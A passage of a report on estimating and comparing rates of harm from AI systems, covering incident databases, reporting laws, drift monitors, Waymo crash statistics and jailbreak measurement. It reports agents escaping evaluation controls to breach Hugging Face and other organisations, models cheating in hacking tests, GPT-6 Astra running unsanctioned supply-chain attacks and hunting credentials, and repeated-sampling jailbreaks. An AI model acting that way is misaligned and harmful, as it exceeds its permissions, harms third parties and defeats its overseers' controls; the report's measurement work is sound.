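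The databases are still useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to include in a specification. They would be more useful for estimating rates if entries named the exact version of the system, because an assessor could then look for usage figures for that version. Bieringer and colleagues propose a reporting form for security incidents that records the version. The form also records weaknesses separately from incidents, since a weakness can cause several incidents and an incident can involve more than one weakness. Assessors need this distinction because ten incidents from one weakness that the developer has since repaired are much weaker evidence about harm next year than ten incidents with unrelated causes.

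### Agents in other organisations' systems

In July 2026 AI agents harmed an organisation that wasn't using them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also accessed other third-party systems.

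The intrusion is well documented, but calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable runs without an intrusion. One intrusion in 1,000 evaluations would be a rate of 0.1%, and one in 100,000 would be 0.001%. Another company estimating its own risk would need a different denominator, such as the number of organisations whose systems agents could have reached in a year.

Neither rate would apply directly to agents that customers use, because the models ran under reduced safeguards and the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. But an assessor who counted only released products would record no harm to Hugging Face. If the purpose is to estimate how secure third parties are, the specification should include harm from testing as a separate figure.

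The full extent of such an incident may also take months to emerge. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the breach appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

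Outside checks covered only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. In a separate notice, OpenAI (2026) said that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike were helping it verify the effects on Hugging Face and other third parties.

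Delays like these make the latest month look safer than it was. An assessor can partly correct for this by using how long earlier incidents took to discover. If companies discovered half of past incidents within a month, 10 known incidents from the latest month suggest a total of about 20. The correction assumes that companies still take as long to discover incidents, and it leaves out those that nobody ever discovers.

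### Estimating what nobody reported

The man on warfarin appears in a list of incidents only if somebody notices the bleed, connects it with the chatbot and reports it. If people notice 50% of such bleeds, connect 40% of those with the chatbot and report 25% of those they connect, the list includes 5% of the bleeds, and the true number is 20 times the reported one. Assessors seldom know these percentages, but they can sometimes estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two lists.

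Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Suppose a hospital network knows of 60 incidents involving the medicines chatbot, a consumer group knows of 40, and 12 are on both lists. The hospitals' list therefore contains 12 of the consumer group's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.3, or 200. In general,

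total ≈ (length of list A × length of list B) / number on both.

The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so an estimated total of 200 means about 112 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents are on both. A standard correction for small numbers gives a total of 191, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 265.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same news stories violate this assumption. Suppose there were 500 incidents and newspapers covered 80 of them. If two databases draw on those stories and list 60 and 40 incidents, they should have about 30 in common (60 × 40 / 80). The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 30, or 80, which is the number of incidents that newspapers covered and leaves out the other 420. Most of the databases that Bieringer and colleagues compare rely on media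 articles, so applying the formula to two of them would probably produce a similar underestimate.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If the hospitals record mostly bleeds and the consumer group mostly overcharging, few incidents will be on both lists. An overlap of four would give an estimate of 600. The estimate also rises when analysts fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise it from 200 to about 267.

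Lists from unrelated sources, such as hospital staff and the provider's own logs, suit the method better. Even then, a fatal bleed is more likely than a minor one to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low, so the assessor should estimate severe and mild cases separately. To turn the resulting count of harms into a rate, the assessor also needs the exposure over the same period.

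### Duties to report

Laws that make developers report incidents could reduce the dependence on newspapers. The table shows the main duties in the European Union, California and New York.

| Provision | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the rules for high-risk systems |
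| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

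The 15-, 10- and 2-day deadlines in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so providers will probably file few reports under it before those dates.

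A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail to Article 55. Bieringer and colleagues write that reports under the code should include the affected models, root causes and any fail-safe measures.

The harms in most of this report's examples fall far below California's threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries that follow theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Twenty bleeds after wrong answers from the medicines chatbot, for example, would not qualify.

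None of these provisions requires developers to report how much people used the system, so even perfect compliance would produce a count of incidents but not a rate. A regulator could easily fix this by asking for the number of users, messages or agent runs in the same period. Developers also can't report harms they never hear about. Those that monitor their products closely will have more to report, so a low number of reports may reflect poor monitoring.

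### Noticing a change after an update

Providers update their systems often, and an update can make harm more or less frequent. When harm is rare, the change can take months to show up in the counts. Suppose the medicines chatbot normally contributes to 20 serious bleeds a year, an average of five every three months. At that rate, there is about a 3% chance of ten or more in a three-month period, so ten would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if an update doubles the rate, the chance of reaching ten within three months is only about 54%.

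That assumes the provider learns of every bleed. If it hears of only 5%, it will learn of about one a year before the update and two a year after, and won't notice the increase for years. Publicity can also make bleeds seem more common. If a newspaper story raises the share that people report from 5% to 10%, reports will double while the number of bleeds stays the same.

Monitoring harmful answers is usually quicker than counting injuries, because harmful answers are much more common. This works as long as people keep acting on such answers as often as before and are harmed as much when they do. An update that makes the chatbot sound more confident could increase injuries without increasing harmful answers, because more people might follow its wrong advice.

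#### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

A provider that monitors a system by testing each week's data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that avoids this buildup of false alarms. The test also doesn't raise an alarm when users' questions change in ways that don't make the system perform worse.

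The provider first calculates an upper bound, *U*, on the system's error rate under normal conditions. After release, it calculates a lower bound, *L*, on the average error rate so far. It makes *L* cautious enough to hold at every check with high probability, however many checks there are. It raises an alarm when

*L* > *U* + tolerance,

where the tolerance is the largest increase it is prepared to accept. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

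The average since the start can hide a recent change if the earlier record is long and good. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful for 100 weeks, an update raises this to 2%, and the tolerance is half a percentage point. The average takes another 100 weeks to reach 1.5%, so even a provider that knew every error would wait almost two years for an alarm. Starting a new average at each update removes this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

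The test also needs somebody to label answers correctly, and a pharmacist's time is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels from a machine and use the human ones to correct them. In the simplest version,

estimated rate = machine's rate on unchecked answers + (human's rate − machine's rate on checked answers).

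For example, a grading model flags as harmful 3% of 10,000 answers that no human has checked. On another 500 answers, the model flags 2.6% and a pharmacist finds 2% harmful. The estimated rate of harmful answers is 3% + (2% − 2.6%), or 2.4%. If the 500 answers are a random sample, this correction cancels the model's errors on average, even if the model is bad, but a bad model improves precision very little. The method can give the model's labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human labels.

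Zhang and colleagues tested this on image recognition, a telecommunications task and a small language model answering standard test questions. For the language model, they simulated a harmful change by adding questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the version with human labels alone at about step 530. With images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for human labels alone. The machine labels therefore shortened the delay between passing the limit and raising the alarm by about 12% for the language model and 20% for images.

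False alarms stayed below the chosen level in repeated trials without a harmful change. But that level was 25% in most of the experiments, which many providers would find too high. None of the tests involved harm to people, and the errors were common enough for one human label per step to be useful. For a harm that occurs twice in a million answers, a pharmacist who checked one random answer per step would wait an average of 500,000 steps to see one case.

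#### A proposal to find the source of the risk

An alarm alone doesn't identify the cause of a problem. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that would also estimate whether the problem comes from a system's data, hardware or model, and then adjust that part. It would learn how the system normally behaves, measure how unexpected each new reply is, and update its estimates for the three sources.

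In a worked example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about a combination of drugs, it answers cautiously 96% of the time, for instance by citing a source or suggesting a review. This time it replies, without a source, that no special monitoring is needed. The system's monitor had given such replies a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, which exceeds a threshold of 2.5. Using similar past cases, the monitor calculates a 97.7% probability that the risk from the system's data is elevated. The monitor then switches off an unreliable source and lets the assistant give confident answers only when two approved sources agree.

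All of these figures are illustrative, and Banerjee and Raju state that they have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. Their mathematical guarantees hold only under assumptions that somebody would have to check for each system. The 97.7% is a level of confidence that a hidden quantity in the monitor's model is above zero, not a patient's chance of harm.

Surprise is a weak sign of harm, as the paper acknowledges. If 4% of normal replies are unusual, the monitor will flag them even when nothing has changed. The monitor would not rate advice to take ibuprofen while on warfarin as surprising at all if the chatbot had always given it. CENTRY also calculates risk ratings for unsurprising replies, but it bases those ratings on learned patterns of behaviour too, not on records of who was hurt.

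#### Releasing to a few people first

A provider can better measure how an update affects harm by giving it to a random tenth of users and leaving the rest on the old version. News stories, seasons and new kinds of question then affect both groups alike, so a difference in the rate of harmful answers is probably due to the update. If the update turns out to be worse, fewer people will have used it than if everyone had received it at once.

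Limited access can reveal problems even without a comparison group. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited group inside the company used under monitoring. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model and its safeguards. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of those safeguards. Without a published number of tasks, we can't use this record to put an upper bound on how often the model would still get around them.

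## Comparing systems with each other, with people and with a limit

A hospital that knows how often a chatbot harms patients still has to compare that rate with another chatbot's rate, the rate for the pharmacist who used to answer the same questions, or the highest rate it will tolerate. Two rates are comparable only if assessors counted the same harms per unit of the same exposure, with a grader equally accurate on both systems. Both systems also need their usual safeguards and a similar mix of users and questions.

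### When the safer system looks worse

Differences in the mix of low-risk and high-risk use can reverse a ranking of systems. In the invented example below, a session is one visit to a chatbot, and high-risk sessions are those with patients on blood thinners.

| Chatbot | Harms per 10,000 low-risk sessions | Harms per 10,000 high-risk sessions | Share of sessions that are low-risk | Harms per 10,000 sessions overall |
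|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 90% | 2.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 16 | 50% | 8.4 |

System B's harm rate is 20% lower than system A's in each risk group, but its overall rate is almost three times A's because half of B's sessions are high-risk, compared with a tenth of A's. This could easily happen if doctors knew that B was safer and recommended it to their frailest patients.

The assessor can correct for this by applying both chatbots' group rates to the same mix. If 70% of the hospital's own sessions are low-risk, A would cause 6.7 harms per 10,000 sessions there and B 5.4. B would have the lower overall rate with any mix, since its rate is lower in both groups. If A were better for low-risk patients and B for high-risk ones, the ranking would depend on the mix, and the hospital might do best to buy both.

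The correction works only for recorded differences between the patient groups. If B's high-risk patients are also older than A's and nobody recorded age, B will still look worse than it is. Assigning patients to the chatbots at random would balance the unrecorded differences too, apart from chance variation.

### How many harms it takes to tell two systems apart

The *rate ratio* is one system's harm rate divided by another's. Suppose chatbot C contributes to 12 harms in 100,000 sessions and chatbot D to 20 in 100,000, with the same mix of patients. The ratio is 0.6. If the two counts are *a* and *b*, the approximate 95% limits are

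ratio × e^(±1.96 √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)),

which here gives 0.29 to 1.23. The interval includes 1, so the data don't show that C is safer. They don't show that the two are equally safe either, because C might cause less than a third of D's harm or almost a quarter more.

For a given ratio, the relative width of the interval depends on the number of harms, not the number of sessions, and the smaller of the two harm counts matters most. Even if the hospital knew D's rate exactly, the interval would narrow only to about 0.34 to 1.06, because C would still have only 12 harms.

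Before a comparison starts, an assessor can estimate how many sessions it needs. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each system needs about

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

sessions. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, in a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Telling a rate of 1 per 10,000 from a rate of 2 per 10,000 takes about 235,000 sessions with each system. If C's and D's true rates are 12 and 20 per 100,000, the hospital needs about 390,000 sessions with each, almost four times as many as it had.

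Ranking several systems adds another source of error. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported how often five models cheated in the same set of hacking tests at AISI, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If AISI also ran the other models 475 times each, the 2.7-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 6.9 percentage points.

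Five models make ten pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level creates ten chances of finding a "significant" difference where none exists. Testing each pair at the 0.5% level instead keeps the overall chance of a false finding below 5%. Under the same assumption about the number of runs, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would still be significant at this stricter level. If the runs include repeated attempts at the same task, the evidence is weaker than these calculations suggest.

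### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars offer the best data for comparing an AI system with people, because companies know how far the cars drove and must report crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

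| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Somebody was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag went off in the Waymo car, or in the human driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

These figures include crashes regardless of fault. The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Establishing that would take about 275 million miles of driving, even if nobody died.

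Waymo gets police reports through public records requests and marks a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The count of three could therefore rise, but the reduction would still be about 90% even if the count doubled.

#### People inside and outside the car

Waymo's passengers are users, while pedestrians and people in other cars are third parties. The airbag figures suggest that passengers gain more than people in other vehicles. Subtracting the bottom row from the one above it gives the rate of crashes in which airbags went off only in other vehicles. This rate was 0.24 per million miles for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of a little over half. The reduction was 95% for crashes in which an airbag went off in the Waymo car.

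An airbag can deploy without anyone being injured, and an average of all injury crashes includes both passengers and people outside the car. Waymo classifies each crash by its most serious injury, whoever suffered it, to avoid focusing on its own passengers. It also gives separate figures for some people outside the car. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, whereas human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes. Nine injured cyclists, compared with 65 for human drivers.

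Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for crashes between vehicles at intersections. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the estimated 404 or so for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, also separated crashes into eleven groups. Such a breakdown helps developers decide what to improve and prevents a large gain at intersections from hiding a poor result elsewhere.

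#### Choosing the human baseline

The mix problem from the chatbot example also applies to streets. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, across and within cities. If it had compared its overall rate with Phoenix drivers alone, it would have found a 66% reduction in injury crashes instead of 82%.

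The correction doesn't account for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. The human rates also exclude freeways, and the five areas where Waymo operates get little snow, so the comparison provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in a blizzard.

Waymo must report even minor contact, while people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore also raises the human injury rate to include unreported crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

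A comparison can also mislead when its two rates count different units. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo car hits a human-driven one, Waymo's records contain one crashed Waymo car, so the right comparison is with crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 1.8 times as dangerous if it were compared with the crash rate instead.

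Miles between crashes are also easy to misread. Suppose one system drives a million miles per crash where human drivers on the same roads drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where human drivers drive 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles between crashes than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.14 million miles and found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but only about 50% fewer police-reported crashes of any severity. Both figures can be right, because a car can avoid a larger share of serious collisions than of minor ones.

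#### Which human drivers?

Waymo's baseline includes everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is appropriate for judging whether streets would become safer if Waymo's cars replaced average driving, but not for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Waymo says that there are no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage, and that sober, attentive miles are hard to measure because nobody is attentive all the time.

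Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used another baseline in a joint study of third-party insurance claims. They compared Waymo's cars with people driving the latest generation of vehicles, which have better safety features than older ones. This helps to separate better driving from newer cars. The claims data also come from insurers, not police reports, so they don't have the same gaps. But Waymo collaborated on this study of its own cars.

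Waymo's other comparisons share that weakness, since its own researchers developed many of the methods. But the company has to report crashes to the American road safety regulator, which can investigate inconsistencies, and it publishes files that let outsiders repeat the calculation. Repeating it wouldn't show whether the baseline is fair, and would still leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. Waymo excludes these even if its car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. If driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do, for instance by braking unexpectedly, the comparison will miss the difference.

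### Comparing language models

Nobody has comparable figures for language models, so developers and researchers mostly compare how often models fail tests. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a chatbot by comparing its rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference system. The grade therefore depends on the choice of reference. If a chatbot gives unsafe replies to 1% of prompts and the reference to 2%, the ratio is 0.5. If the reference gave unsafe replies to only 0.5%, the ratio would be 2, even though the chatbot would be just as safe.

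Many other comparisons use the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often can't support claims that one model is safer or one attack more effective. They consider a comparison meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

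#### One attempt against 392

Their main example is a paper in which Huang and colleagues tested two ways to *jailbreak* a model, which means getting it to comply with a request it should refuse. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the paper reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The older method revised the text added after each request over 500 steps and then took a single reply. The new one took eight replies at each of 49 settings, which gave it 392 chances to succeed with each request, and used another model to choose the reply that looked most harmful. If those chances were independent, an attack that works 1% of the time on a single try would succeed at least once in about 98% of cases.

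Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20% at almost every setting. But more randomness in the replies raised the chance that at least one of 49 replies would be harmful, because it gave more requests a small chance of success. In another test, they sent each harmful request 50 times without a jailbreak and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The two studies used different graders, but the similar results suggest that repetition may account for much of the jailbreak's success.

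A rate for 392 attempts may be the right quantity for a patient attacker who can try as often as they like, but then the other method should get 392 attempts as well.

#### Requests and graders that distort the comparison

A test can also count harmless behaviour as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the "harmful" requests in the study of 17 jailbreaks included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They also looked at ten requests about political activities, and judged that OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited complying with one and clearly allowed complying with two, while the other seven were borderline. A model that refused all ten would get a better safety score than one that answered only the two allowed requests.

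A grader can make two equally safe models look different, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each model succeed 50% of the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. But its mistakes differ between the models, as the table shows (the middle columns follow from the other figures).

| Model | True success rate | Harmful replies the grader flags | Harmless replies the grader flags | Measured success rate |
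|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Second | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The correction for grader mistakes described in the section on testing before release gives 50% for both models, but only if the assessor measures the grader's accuracy on each model separately. Few jailbreaking studies report accuracy for each model, though it can differ between them. In one study, two graders often marked a type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

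*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues' diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't identify which problems more data would solve. In the examples above, it is fairly clear that a million more replies would make the 46% and the 60% more precise but would not correct them.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In a *supply-chain attack*, an attacker puts malicious code into software that the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) describes AISI's tests of how often OpenAI's models attempt this without permission. The models had to solve difficult hacking challenges, and some attacked outside software developers who had nothing to do with the challenge. Everything happened in a simulation, so nobody was harmed. According to Help Net Security's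 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the attacks got as far as malicious code in 29.2% of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-5.5.

The ratio between Astra and Sol is about 4.6. AISI ran each of 100 scenarios five times, which would give about 500 runs per model. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 3.2 to 6.8. If five runs of the same scenario gave no more information than one, the interval would be about 2 to 11. Either way, chance is a poor explanation for the difference in this test.

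The implications of this difference for people outside the test are less certain. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. A model wrote the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour, and most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Ten of the scenarios were those in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests, which could have biased the comparison against it. But Astra acted against outside targets in only 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If all scenarios counted equally, it must have completed attacks in about 27% of runs on the other 90, so the selection explains little of the difference.

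Adding one sentence to the instructions made a larger difference than the choice of model. When AISI told Astra that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the rate at which Astra acted against outside targets on those ten scenarios fell from 52% to 8% (4 of 49 runs). A company might therefore reduce this risk more by writing clear instructions for its agents than by switching from Astra to Sol, though AISI didn't report how the added sentence affected Sol.

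Identical conditions can also affect models differently. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a person had been there to refuse, Astra's rate might have fallen while Sol's stayed the same.

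The rates also combine willingness with skill. Many runs ended because the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated users) or get a disposable email account, so a less capable model may get less far with the same intention. Independent evidence suggests that Sol is less capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every time to take over a well-defended simulated network, while Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The distinction between willingness and skill doesn't matter much for the security of third parties today, since a failed attack does less damage. It matters for forecasts, because a more skilled successor to Sol could have a higher rate without being more willing to attack.

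Souly and colleagues consider *simulation awareness* the main limitation. Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its environment were real, and they believe this may have caused some of its attacks. They still find the behaviour concerning. If Astra noticed the simulation more often than Sol did, the true ratio could be smaller than 4.6.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models the other way. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that in the coding simulation mentioned earlier, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times in 54,218 tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's is about 0.31 to 0.70. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials such as passwords. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate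 security and safety restrictions overall. It also added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Both rankings may be right, because the tasks differ, and a small change in the mix of tasks could reverse the ranking. Suppose a customer's agent misbehaves at the rates OpenAI measured on coding tasks and at the rates AISI measured on hacking challenges, and each flag or attack counts as one incident. Astra would cause fewer incidents than Sol if challenges like AISI's made up less than about 0.3% of the tasks, and more if they made up a larger share. This threshold is only an illustration, because OpenAI and AISI counted different things.

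### Setting a limit

A system can be safer than every competitor and still be too dangerous, so judging its safety also requires a limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe the limits that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power. His upper limit was a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person, similar to everyday risks that people accept. His target for designers was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards.

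For an AI system with a million users, Starr's upper limit would allow 100 deaths a year, and his design target would allow one death a century. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, also uses two levels. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If the risk falls between these levels, operators have to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

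Limits in different units need to be converted before they can be compared. For example, the aviation target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while another limit might be 1 in 10,000 per year. For someone who flies 100 hours a year, the aviation target allows a yearly risk of one in ten million from each system that meets it. That is 1,000 times stricter than the yearly limit.

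AI systems have no agreed equivalent. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own ideas of tolerable risk. They cite Starr's view that, in a democracy, experts should measure risks and representative institutions should decide which to accept. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the same conflict of interest arises when a chatbot's provider decides how many bleeds are acceptable. Waymo states that its comparison with human drivers doesn't establish that its cars are "safe enough". It decides that through its own safety process before release.

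A limit for each person may also not be enough. Starr distinguished *individual risk* from *societal risk*, the probability of an event that kills many people. Later writers define individual risk as a single person's yearly probability of death. Each firm's risk can be the same whether the bookkeeper's 40 client firms lose their accounts in separate accidents or all in one. To guard against the single large accident, the bookkeeper would need another limit on the probability of losing many firms' accounts together.

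#### The best estimate or the upper bound

Suppose a hospital tolerates five serious bleeds per million conversations with a chatbot, and a trial of a million conversations finds two. The best estimate of two per million is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound of about 6.3 per million is above it. Whether the chatbot passes therefore depends on which figure the hospital compares with its limit.

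The table shows how often each rule would let a chatbot pass, assuming that bleeds are independent.

| True rate per million | Conversations in the trial | Passes if the best estimate must meet the limit | Passes if the upper bound must meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (too high) | 1 million | 45% | 2% |
| 2 (acceptable) | 1 million | 98% | 41% |
| 6 (too high) | 10 million | 11% | under 1% |
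| 2 (acceptable) | 10 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the small trial, judging chatbots by the best estimate approves almost half of those that are slightly too dangerous, while judging them by the upper bound rejects most of the acceptable ones. A larger trial makes both mistakes rarer.

The upper bound seems the better default, because a provider can't lower it by collecting less data. But patients may wait longer for a chatbot that would be better than what they have now. The hospital can reduce this delay by giving the chatbot to a few patients first and widening access as the bound falls. For limits as low as those in aviation, the hospital would need evidence besides tests.

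### No worse than what it replaces

An assessor can ask whether a system is at least as safe as the person or program it replaces, instead of setting an absolute limit. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe this kind of comparison in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Assessors often have no agreed right answers to check an AI system against, so they compare it with an existing system or with people. Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody formally certified the existing system either. Showing that a new system is no worse than the old one therefore may not show that it is acceptably safe.

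Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the new system is no worse. If a small trial recorded three harms with the new system and five with the old one, the ratio would be 0.6, but the interval would run from about 0.14 to 2.5, so the new system might be two and a half times as dangerous. The assessor should decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable, say 25%, and then check whether the upper end of the interval is below 1.25. Chatbot C would pass this test against chatbot D, because its upper limit is 1.23, although the data don't show that it is safer.

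If each new version is allowed to cause up to 25% more harm than the last, five updates could triple the harm. Comparing every version with the original system prevents this, and so does an absolute limit.

An absolute limit can increase harm if it excludes a system that is safer than the alternative. For example, a limit of 0.5 injury crashes per million miles would take Waymo's cars off the road, because their current rate is 0.67. More people would be hurt if human drivers with a rate of 3.77 replaced them.

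Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold, at least for safety-critical AI in defence. They argue that AI systems fail in unpredictably different ways from humans, and they cite earlier criticism that misleading comparisons with human drivers have served to excuse unreliable driverless cars. These differences are a good reason to report harms separately and to check for accidents that could affect many people at once, since a thousand copies of a chatbot can all make the same mistake on the same day, which a thousand pharmacists seldom do. Still, it would be odd to ignore the human rate when a hospital is choosing between a chatbot and a pharmacist. It makes more sense to require that the chatbot both meets a limit and is no worse than the pharmacist, with an exception to the limit only where keeping the old system would clearly hurt more people.

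#### Who bears the risk and who gains

Both tests can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose a chatbot replaces a telephone line staffed by pharmacists. Serious harms to users fall from 100 a year to 50, perhaps because users no longer have to wait for an answer. Serious harms to their children and other third parties rise from 10 to 20, because the chatbot doesn't ask who will take the medicine. The total falls from 110 to 70, so the chatbot looks better, but third parties are now twice as likely to be harmed.

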